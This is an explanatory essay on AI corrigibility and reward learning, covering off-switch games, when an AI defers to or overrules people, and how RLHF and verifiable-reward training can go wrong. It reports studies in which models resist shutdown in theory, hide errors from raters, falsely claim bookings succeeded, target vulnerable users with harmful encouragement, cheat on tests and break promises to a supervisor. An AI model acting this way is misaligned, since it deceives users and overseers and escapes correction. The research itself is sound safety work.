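Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. A rational human allows it in the first case and stops it in the second, so the AI's expected returns are:

act: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

switch itself off: 0

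defer: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The AI defers to the human and has no reason to shut itself down or provoke the human into shutting it down. This is an improvement on rewarding an agent for being shut down.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any beliefs about U. If the human is rational, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

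The first term is the average value of the better option in each case. The second is the value of the option that is better on average, so it can't be larger than the first. Δ is strictly positive whenever the AI gives some probability to both the action being good and the action being bad. Even if the AI is 99% sure that the action is good, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.7.

The theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a rational decision-maker's choice worse in expectation. Here the information is whether U is positive, and the human supplies it by pressing the switch or leaving it alone.

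The result no longer holds if the AI models the human as a random part of its environment. Suppose it thinks the human will press the switch half the time, whatever U is. Deferring is then worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, less than the 4 it gets by acting. It therefore makes sense for the AI to guard against the human pressing the switch, just as it would guard against lightning striking its power line.

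The theorem holds even if the human follows a fixed rule for pressing the switch rather than acting strategically, provided that the rule depends on U and the AI knows it does. A standard MDP can't represent this dependence because its reward function is fixed, so nothing a person does can be evidence about it.

### How many mistakes are too many?

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring returns

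0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is better than acting only if e is below one third. The threshold falls quickly as the AI becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | The AI defers if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

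*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calculation like this works for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. It needs only the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. For instance, if the human approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 4 in the first row, the same as acting.

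People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so assuming the same error rate for every decision may be too pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also analyse a noisily rational human. For example, a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/10)) wrongly stops the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

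For an AI whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for the advantage of deferring:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's worth. C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is the AI's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. Deferring to the human benefits the AI only if the first term outweighs this loss, and the first term shrinks as the AI becomes more certain or the human less discerning.

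Sometimes the formula gives the answer most people would want. For example, an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off, because the car has little uncertainty about its task and good reason to doubt the child's judgment.

Designers might try to keep the threshold high by making an AI less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with an AI that gets a noisy estimate of what each customer wants. The AI was most useful to customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

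### Listening is different from deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of a misleading answer makes asking a human worse than acting without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants, but less than 40 if the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. An answer might be misleading because Rob misheard her, or because she was lying or deceiving herself.

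Neth points out that Good's theorem still applies here, although Rob doesn't defer. The theorem covers someone who is free to choose after hearing the answer, whereas deferring means doing what the answer says. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, Rob gains nothing by asking, because it would book the hotel even if she said no.

The threshold in the table is therefore also the point at which an AI would overrule a refusal it had already heard. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that its action is good, and people err 5% of the time. After a refusal, the probability that the action is good is

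0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84

The refusal greatly changes the AI's beliefs, but at 0.84 acting is still worth about 5, so the AI goes ahead.

When people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the AI accepts correction depends on its prior, and an AI with a strange prior can refuse to stop. The off-switch game seemed to offer a safe way to build an AI without specifying the right reward, since the AI would defer whatever it believed. But a good prior over human preferences may be as hard to specify as a good reward. Designers also couldn't easily make the AI ignore the possibility of misleading signals, because a capable assistant needs an accurate picture of how people behave.

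Neth also questions whether an AI would always value information. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes recommend avoiding information because it might mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sensible agent should allow for some chance that its own updating will go wrong. That chance is enough to break the theorem's guarantee, but if it is small, it will usually reduce the value of information only a little. Misleading signals seem the more serious problem in practice, because they are common.

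### Obedience falls as the AI learns

An AI that works with someone for a long time gets more confident about what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot learns about the person's reward from the orders. In the version they analyse, each step is independent of the others, and the best policy is to choose the action with the highest expected reward given the robot's current beliefs.

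They prove that this robot always follows orders if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed an order only when it was the best action. The less rational the person, the more the robot could eventually gain by disobeying, though it also took longer to learn what the person wanted.

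This is useful if the robot's model is right, since a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. But the robot can also become confident in wrong beliefs. Suppose a car models its owner's reward as a fixed weight multiplied by speed. The best speed under this model is either the highest or the lowest available, depending on whether the weight is positive or negative, so the car ignores an order to drive at a medium speed however often the owner repeats it.

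Milli and colleagues simulated robots helping a person who cared about ten features. Robots whose model of the person's preferences left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots too many features rather than too few.

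They also found that a simpler way of learning has two advantages over the theoretically optimal robot's. A robot can ignore its prior and adopt whichever reward makes the orders most likely. With suitable limits on the size of the reward, it then follows a noisily rational person's first order whenever some reward in its model would make that order best. Having the wrong β also doesn't change how it acts.

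This suggests a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them its model can explain individually. If the model fails too often, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI has other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. This possibility became known as the *problem of fully updated deference*, after an entry of that name in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment.

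Suppose an AI is pursuing one of three goals it considers possible when it sees people running for the off switch. It concludes that this goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely to be right. Achieving the right goal is worth 10, and achieving a wrong one is worth 0. If people switch the AI off and pursue the right goal themselves, with less skill, the result is worth 7.

| Option | Expected value |
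|---|---|
| Continue with the present goal | 0 |
| Pick one of the other two | 5 |
| Divide its effort between them | 5 |
| Let people switch it off | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out the right goal, then pursue it | 10, minus the cost of finding out |

Without the last option, the AI lets people switch it off, even though it is better than they are at achieving the goal. With the last option, it resists shutdown if the penalty for finding out is less than 3.

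This can affect the AI's behaviour before it finishes learning. If it can predict that it will one day know enough to manage without people, it already has a reason to survive until then. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its prior, just as an agent with a fixed reward protects that reward from change.

Designers could try to make some of the uncertainty permanent, but the AI has no reason to defer to people if their behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal. Once the AI has learned everything it can, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a constant reward, as in the MDP. Arbital concludes that deference would require an AI that expects its own reasoning to reach the wrong answer even after taking that expectation into account, and nobody has shown how to build one.

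The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the deliberately absurd example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has some reason to keep people around while it doesn't know the colour, but loses that reason once they tell it that the colour is red.

The post also records an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the approach's main critics. Russell objects to the complaint that assistance games merely replace the problem of specifying preferences with that of specifying a rule for learning them. He points out that writing an algorithm for square roots is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argues that if the rule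 leads to the wrong preferences, having learned them from people doesn't make the AI any easier to switch off. If the rule is perfect, the AI still wouldn't let people switch it off, though they would never need to.

However, the objection leaves out what the AI can infer from people's attempt to shut it down. In the table, the people know the right goal, but the AI could achieve more of it than they can. If they were rational and understood that the AI would learn the goal and pursue it, they would let it continue. Their attempt to stop it is therefore evidence against the value in the last row. To resist them, the AI must be confident that they have misjudged what it will do. It might be right, in which case resisting leaves people better off. The danger is an AI that is confident but mistaken, which would require a fault in its prior, its reasoning or its model of people.

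### When the model itself is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of one such fault. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

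The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's value of 1 and shutdown's value of 0, so the AI won't stop even if an order to stop changes its beliefs about θ. There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. All the other cases together contribute at most 1.9, so people would do better not to use the AI, whatever orders they plan to give.

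Suppose designers instead program the AI to shut down whenever it is ordered to, without evaluating the order. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty version will avoid the situation in which the order would work if it can.

Carey found that the usual fixes were fragile. A large reward for shutdown made both the working AI and the faulty one shut down. A simple form of utility indifference worked if avoiding the button slightly reduced the AI's utility, but failed if avoiding it slightly increased that utility, for instance because the AI could use the button's parts for something else.

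A wrong prior can have the same effect as a sign error, and the test that Milli and colleagues propose doesn't catch every fault. For example, an AI might fail to distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees a person repeatedly choose the good action, records that it has predicted them perfectly, and then takes the bad action itself. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify and which works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The AI would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove or ignore it. Carey's paper suggests that such a system is feasible but doesn't provide one.

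### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

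| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore bypasses the human on legacy code, even though the human is perfectly rational, because only the AI knows the type of code.

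Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. A variation on the file example shows how this can happen, again with equally likely combinations:

| | Old laptop | New laptop | Server |
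|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle code | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Aggressive code | −4 | 6 | −4 |

Suppose the human can tell laptops from servers but can't tell the laptops apart, and only the AI knows the type of code. The best arrangement is for the AI always to ask and for the human to approve on laptops, which gives an average payoff of 1. Now suppose the human learns to recognise old laptops. If the AI still asked every time, the human would refuse on old laptops, because the code might be aggressive, and the average would be about 1.33. The average rises to 1.5 if the AI runs gentle code without asking and asks only about aggressive code, so the AI asks half as often even though the human is better informed.

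More information can make the AI defer less to the human, but it never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games. Letting the AI and the human exchange brief messages can also reduce deference. If the AI could tell the human everything it had observed, the human could safely make every decision, but this is hardest when the AI knows far more than a person could take in.

### Limited judgment and options people can't compare

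*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the AI learns what the human wants. Its example is a search for the best risotto. The human compares pairs of recipes with different amounts of butter, and the AI fits a probability distribution over how much the human likes each amount. The AI then decides whether to make a new recipe, ask first or do nothing. The human can't always tell similar recipes apart, so they sometimes choose the worse of the two.

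In this setting, they prove that the AI defers only if it represents its uncertainty about the human's utility. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time. If the AI is certain that a recipe is worth 3, deferring is worth 2.7, so it makes the recipe without asking. If it is certain that the recipe is worth −3, deferring is worth −0.3, so it does nothing, which is worth 0. A system that produces only a best guess, as many neural networks do, therefore never has a reason to ask a fallible person.

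The downside of asking also has to be small, since an AI that is 99% sure in the earlier example gains only 0.2 by asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by the same researchers, considers people who have no preference between two options. Someone who can't compare a safer neighbourhood with a shorter commute may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday if forced to choose. An AI that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as a mistake. If it concludes that the person errs 25% of the time, then according to the earlier table it will defer when 80% sure of an action but not when 90% sure. Letting people answer that they can't compare the options would avoid this false evidence of bad judgment.

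The paper proposes giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of reward from the task can justify carrying on after a person says "shut down". Mathematicians call utilities with this kind of priority non-Archimedean. Designers who use them don't have to choose a large enough finite penalty, but these utilities can have the same drawback as a strict "safety first" ranking, in which the tiniest gain in safety outweighs everything else. The AI also now obeys because its designers ranked obedience first, so its uncertainty about what people want no longer plays any part in that decision.

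### Should an AI always defer?

Defenders of reward uncertainty can accept most of these results. If an AI has good reason to think a person is mistaken, and is right, then obeying that person makes them worse off. Few people would want a car to hand control to a toddler, and Milli and colleagues expect that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. But they say that until the models are much better, designers should make sure that robots "err on the side of obedience".

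This reply is a reasonable account of what helps people, but anyone who makes it concedes a good deal about control. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition requires shutdown to follow the request with probability 1, whatever caused the request. An AI that is uncertain about its reward obeys only when its model of the person implies that it should, and people want an off switch mainly for cases where that model is wrong.

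Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants a mathematical guarantee that an AI will defer to people. Strong assumptions about the AI's reasoning and its access to people's preferences make a proof possible, but a real system may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more systems, but little can be proved from them.

The earlier numbers show why designers might still want more obedience than the AI would choose. Suppose people err 5% of the time and the AI is 99% sure that its actions are good. If that confidence is justified, deferring lowers the average return from 9.7 to about 9.4. If the true figure is 80%, deferring raises the average return from 4 to 7.4. Designers who think there is more than about an 8% chance that the AI is overconfident in this way should make it defer. The AI can't reach the same conclusion, because an AI with that doubt would be less than 99% sure.

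## Do today's language models fit the reinforcement learning picture?

The AI in an off-switch game or an assistance game keeps a probability for each thing a person might want. Companies instead build general-purpose language models by training them to imitate text, then using reinforcement learning to change how they behave. Some of these steps drop assumptions of the standard reinforcement learning formulation, and later steps bring them back.

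### From imitation to reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Neither stage involves a reward in the textbook sense, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats the computer scientist Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of learning to a cake, in which learning from raw text is the bulk of the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The lecture adds that reinforcement learning may now take more than a cherry's share of the computing power used to train models that work as agents.

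To apply reinforcement learning, developers usually treat writing as an MDP. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. *RL in Name Only* argues that such an MDP is degenerate and hardly needs reinforcement learning. The effect of each action is known in advance, so there is no environment to discover. This criticism is weaker for a model that runs programs or searches the web, because the results can't be fully predicted.

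One advantage of the MDP is that its state contains the whole conversation, so the reward can depend on anything in it. The owner who wanted exactly one gate open could easily express that here.

### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two replies to the same prompt x. Developers fit a reward model r to these choices by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, other reply))

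where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the noisily rational model of comparisons again. If the reward model scores reply A at 2 and reply B at 1, it predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does choose A and 1.31 if they choose B. If raters choose A 90% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 2.2.

The developers then train the language model, which is the policy π, to write replies that score well:

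maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π‖π₀)

Here y is the reply, π₀ is the model as it was before this stage, and KL measures how far π has moved from it. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The best policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Suppose the original model flatters the user 10% of the time and gives a plain answer otherwise, and the reward model scores flattery at 3 and the plain answer at 1. With λ at 1, the trained model flatters 45% of the time. This rises to 86% with λ at 0.5, and to practically 100% with λ at 0.1. The penalty limits optimisation, and Marklund and colleagues proved that this kind of limit can make a poor reward useful. Again, though, it is difficult for designers to know where to set the limit.

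A model that flatters the user 45% of the time picks its replies at random in fixed proportions. This randomness doesn't reflect uncertainty about the reward, so the model has no incentive to ask the user which reply they would prefer.

| Training stage | Source of the signal | Is the objective given? | Where people are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Text and example replies | There is no reward | They write the examples |
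| Fitting a reward model | Comparisons | No, developers infer it | They supply the evidence |
| Training on the reward model | The fitted scores | Yes | Outside the problem |
| Training on users' ratings | Thumbs up or down | No, it depends on the user's reaction | In the environment |
| Training on checked tasks | A program, such as a set of tests | Yes | Outside the problem |

RLHF therefore uses people's choices as evidence about an unknown objective, then trains the policy as if the resulting estimate were certain. The reward model usually gives each reply a single score, with no indication of how many comparisons support it, even when the reply is unlike anything the raters saw. Developers can change the objective between rounds of training by collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model, but within each round the objective is fixed.

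### When raters see only part of what happened

If raters see everything and choose according to the formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when raters see less. In one example, an agent installs software on someone's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

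Suppose that in this example a working installation is worth 5, a failed one −3, and a failed one with its errors hidden −4, because the fault is harder to find. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The installation works half the time, and the log of a success looks the same whether or not the agent is hiding errors. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped the installation and that it hid a failure. The rater therefore values such a log at −2, the average of 0 and −4.

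| What the agent does | Actual average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors, but a more suspicious rater would prevent this. If the rater thought more than 75% of empty logs concealed a failure, an empty log would look worse than an error message, and the agent would do better by showing errors.

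Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation, in which the agent leads raters to overestimate it more and so scores better. They call the opposite fault overjustification. The agent gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. For instance, if successful installations normally print no message, an agent might print a long log that the user doesn't want, because a sceptical rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing.

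The main theorem assumes that the state fully determines what raters see. If one policy is best according to RLHF but not in fact, and another is best in fact but not according to RLHF, then the first must show at least one of the two faults relative to the second.

Designers could try to correct for what raters miss. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three. But this correction requires another model of people, one of what raters believe when they see a given log, and that model can be wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in it do little harm if the feedback is otherwise sufficient. The feedback isn't sufficient in the installation example, where a success looks the same with or without hidden errors, so comparisons can't reveal whether the user would mind the difference.

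### When the model can influence its raters

Companies can also train models on the ratings users give during ordinary conversations. The user is then part of the environment, and the model's replies affect the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model this way in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users.

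In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

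Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. This earns more reward than treating all users the same way. Suppose ordinary users give a reward of 1 for good advice and 0 for encouragement, and the vulnerable 2% do the reverse. Always giving good advice earns 0.98 on average and always encouraging earns 0.02, but a model that can tell the users apart earns 1. Someone who checked the model's conversations with 20 random users would have a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

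The descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which may be a clearer cue than real conversations provide. Still, when Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the harmful behaviour barely decreased, although the model scored better on standard safety tests. They also used another language model to filter out bad conversations, which helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

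This is a mild form of reward tampering. One proposed way to avoid it is to train models in an assistance game, as with AssistanceZero, instead of on people's ratings.

### Tests instead of people

Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or by running the model's code. This method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), is the most literal case of a given objective, and the model can't score well by flattering a human rater. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes RLHF, feedback from AI systems and RLVR all as training against a compressed proxy for what people want. The proxy in RLVR can fail just as the vacuum robot's reward did, because a model rewarded for passing tests may find a way to pass them without writing a correct program.

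To measure how often models cheat, researchers give them coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, in coding environments that it could exploit. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of contradictory tasks it had not seen in training.

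They also tested whether good character would prevent this. Before the coding stage, they taught some copies of the model a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, using documents about the rule, examples of following it, and reinforcement learning that rewarded following it. These copies still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution. But these copies continued to cheat less than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding ones, such as composing a thank-you note graded by counting certain phrases.

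Cheating can also start in the imitation stage. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that a model learns to cheat even if only 1% of the worked solutions it imitates contain cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this behavior and spreads it to other kinds of task.

The effects can go beyond cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The instructions described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Over five training runs, they compared the model's cheating with its behaviour in unrelated situations. In one of these, the model acts as a trading assistant whose programme will expand if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. The model became more willing to do harmful things of this kind in the runs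 where it learned to cheat, but not in the others.

This was largely prevented in runs where the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models in those runs still cheated, but elsewhere they behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no benefit from such wording on the models it tested.

They also tried to teach the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model described cheating favourably in interviews, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Combined misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them. Jose and Stastny think the original training text had already linked cheating with bad character, and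 that the documents may have strengthened that link instead of breaking it.

The reward was the same with both sets of instructions, and both groups of models learned to earn it by cheating, but they behaved differently elsewhere. The reward function alone therefore doesn't predict what a trained model will do in new situations.

### Does a trained model pursue reward?

The textbook defines the best policy as the one that maximises return, so it is tempting to think that a trained model is trying to get reward. Common training algorithms don't need this to be true. In a simplified version of one of them, the model makes several attempts at a task, and the change in its parameters is proportional to

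Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(attempt i)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. If four attempts get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the first attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

Training uses the reward only to weight what the model did. It strengthens whatever reasoning led to the successful attempt, whether that reasoning was about a bug or about what the tests check. When all four attempts pass, every weight is zero and the model doesn't change, whatever its reasons were. On this view, reward shapes a policy but is not in general the policy's goal.

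Training selects models for high reward, but that doesn't necessarily mean it will eventually produce models that seek reward. If finishing the task and getting the reward always go together in training, then training selects equally for models that seek either one. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many people use contraception.

The reply is stronger for language models than for a simple game-playing program. Before reinforcement learning starts, language models have already been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning. They can therefore already reason about what a grader will reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this reasoning. This reasoning may also be useful in every environment, whereas a habit such as checking for a particular bug helps in only a few.

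A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user act alike whenever the grader rewards helping, so ordinary behaviour can't show which of the two a model is. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, its beliefs about the grader influence it more than its beliefs about users. The documents had to cover users as well as the grader, because a helpful model that read only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

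They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader's influence grew over the run, while the balance between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

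In the clearest test, which was about honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but its task turned out to require that tool.

| What the documents say | Early checkpoint breaks the promise | Late checkpoint breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

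Swapping the documents changed the early checkpoint's rate by 16 percentage points and the late checkpoint's by 78. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have scored higher on an honesty test run under those conditions.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one style test on gpt-oss-120b, the grader's average influence was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the forms of cheating these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something more general than those specific methods.

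These results come mostly from short coding tasks, and the trend over time comes from a single training run. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. A model that follows its grader doesn't necessarily value reward for its own sake or plan to collect as much as possible over time. Such a model is quite different from the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, which takes lasting control of the camera. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that trained models ignore reward.

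Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning matters in language models. Some think that these models get most of their abilities from imitation, which would make them less dangerous than systems built mainly by reinforcement learning and search. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that is thousands of tokens long and graded only as a pass or a fail provides at most one bit of information, while imitation provides a target for every token. The reasoning that models write down is also still mostly readable, as one would expect if human text shaped it.

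The argument about information seems right, but it is a poor guide to risk. Learning the capital of every country takes many more bits than learning to finish the task whatever the user said, but that tendency matters more for control. Jose and Stastny's training lasted only 24 steps. Imitation isn't always protective either, because it can teach a model to cheat. Most people who make the argument about information expect more reinforcement learning to dilute whatever decency models absorbed from human text, and the o3 results are consistent with that.

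The failures companies have seen in practice often look like excessive commitment to a task. When Anthropic investigated incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, it found that the models had pursued their assigned task narrowly and recklessly, but it found no evidence that they had goals beyond that task.

### Instructions as objectives

The user assigns the task in such cases by writing text. A person who asks a model to book a flight doesn't write a reward function, and the model normally receives no reward while it works. During training, a reward r(x, y) scored a reply y to an instruction x. Training over many instructions produces one policy that can take on many tasks, and the user chooses among them by writing x. Unlike an assistance game, the formula doesn't make the model treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wants rather than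 as an order.

The user's objective can therefore conflict with the training reward. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader would reward an even one. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged the request and then set it aside to satisfy the grader.

Instructions do solve some problems that written reward functions have. A short instruction such as "no blackouts" can be enough, because the model interprets it using what it learned from human text. Users can also replace an instruction halfway through a task without retraining the model, whereas changing the objective of an ordinary MDP creates a new problem. They add the new instruction to the conversation, and a well-trained model will usually act on it.

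Whether a model obeys the user depends on what training rewarded. Suppose a model in training is working on a program, and the user tells it not to edit the tests. It gets a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. If the model obeys, it passes 40% of the time. If it edits the tests, it always passes unless the checker detects the edit, in which case it gets 0. Training therefore favours disobedience if the checker catches fewer than 60% of the edits.

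Developers can directly train a model to accept correction by interrupting it during training tasks, telling it to stop or do something else, and rewarding it for complying. But a rater or a program still has to judge whether it complied, and a model that hides errors from its log can also hide work it continued after being told to stop.

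## What if preferences change or people disagree?

When a user interrupts an AI and tells it to do something else, they may be correcting a mistake or may have changed their mind. An assistance game covers only the first case because it assumes, like the standard formulation, that the objective stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the objective belongs to a single human.

Russell lists both limits among the open problems of his approach. Newborn babies don't have the rich preferences of adults, so people must acquire them. He suspects they do this partly by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting preferences that explain how those around them behave. It is then unclear whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. The machine might also gradually change someone's preferences into ones that are easier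 to satisfy.

### Before or after the change

Suppose a person values A at 10 and B at 0. If an AI persuaded them, they would value A at 0 and B at 15.

| What the AI does | Value by the earlier preferences | Value by the preferences the person ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Provides A | 10 | 10 |
| Persuades the person, then provides B | 0 | 15 |

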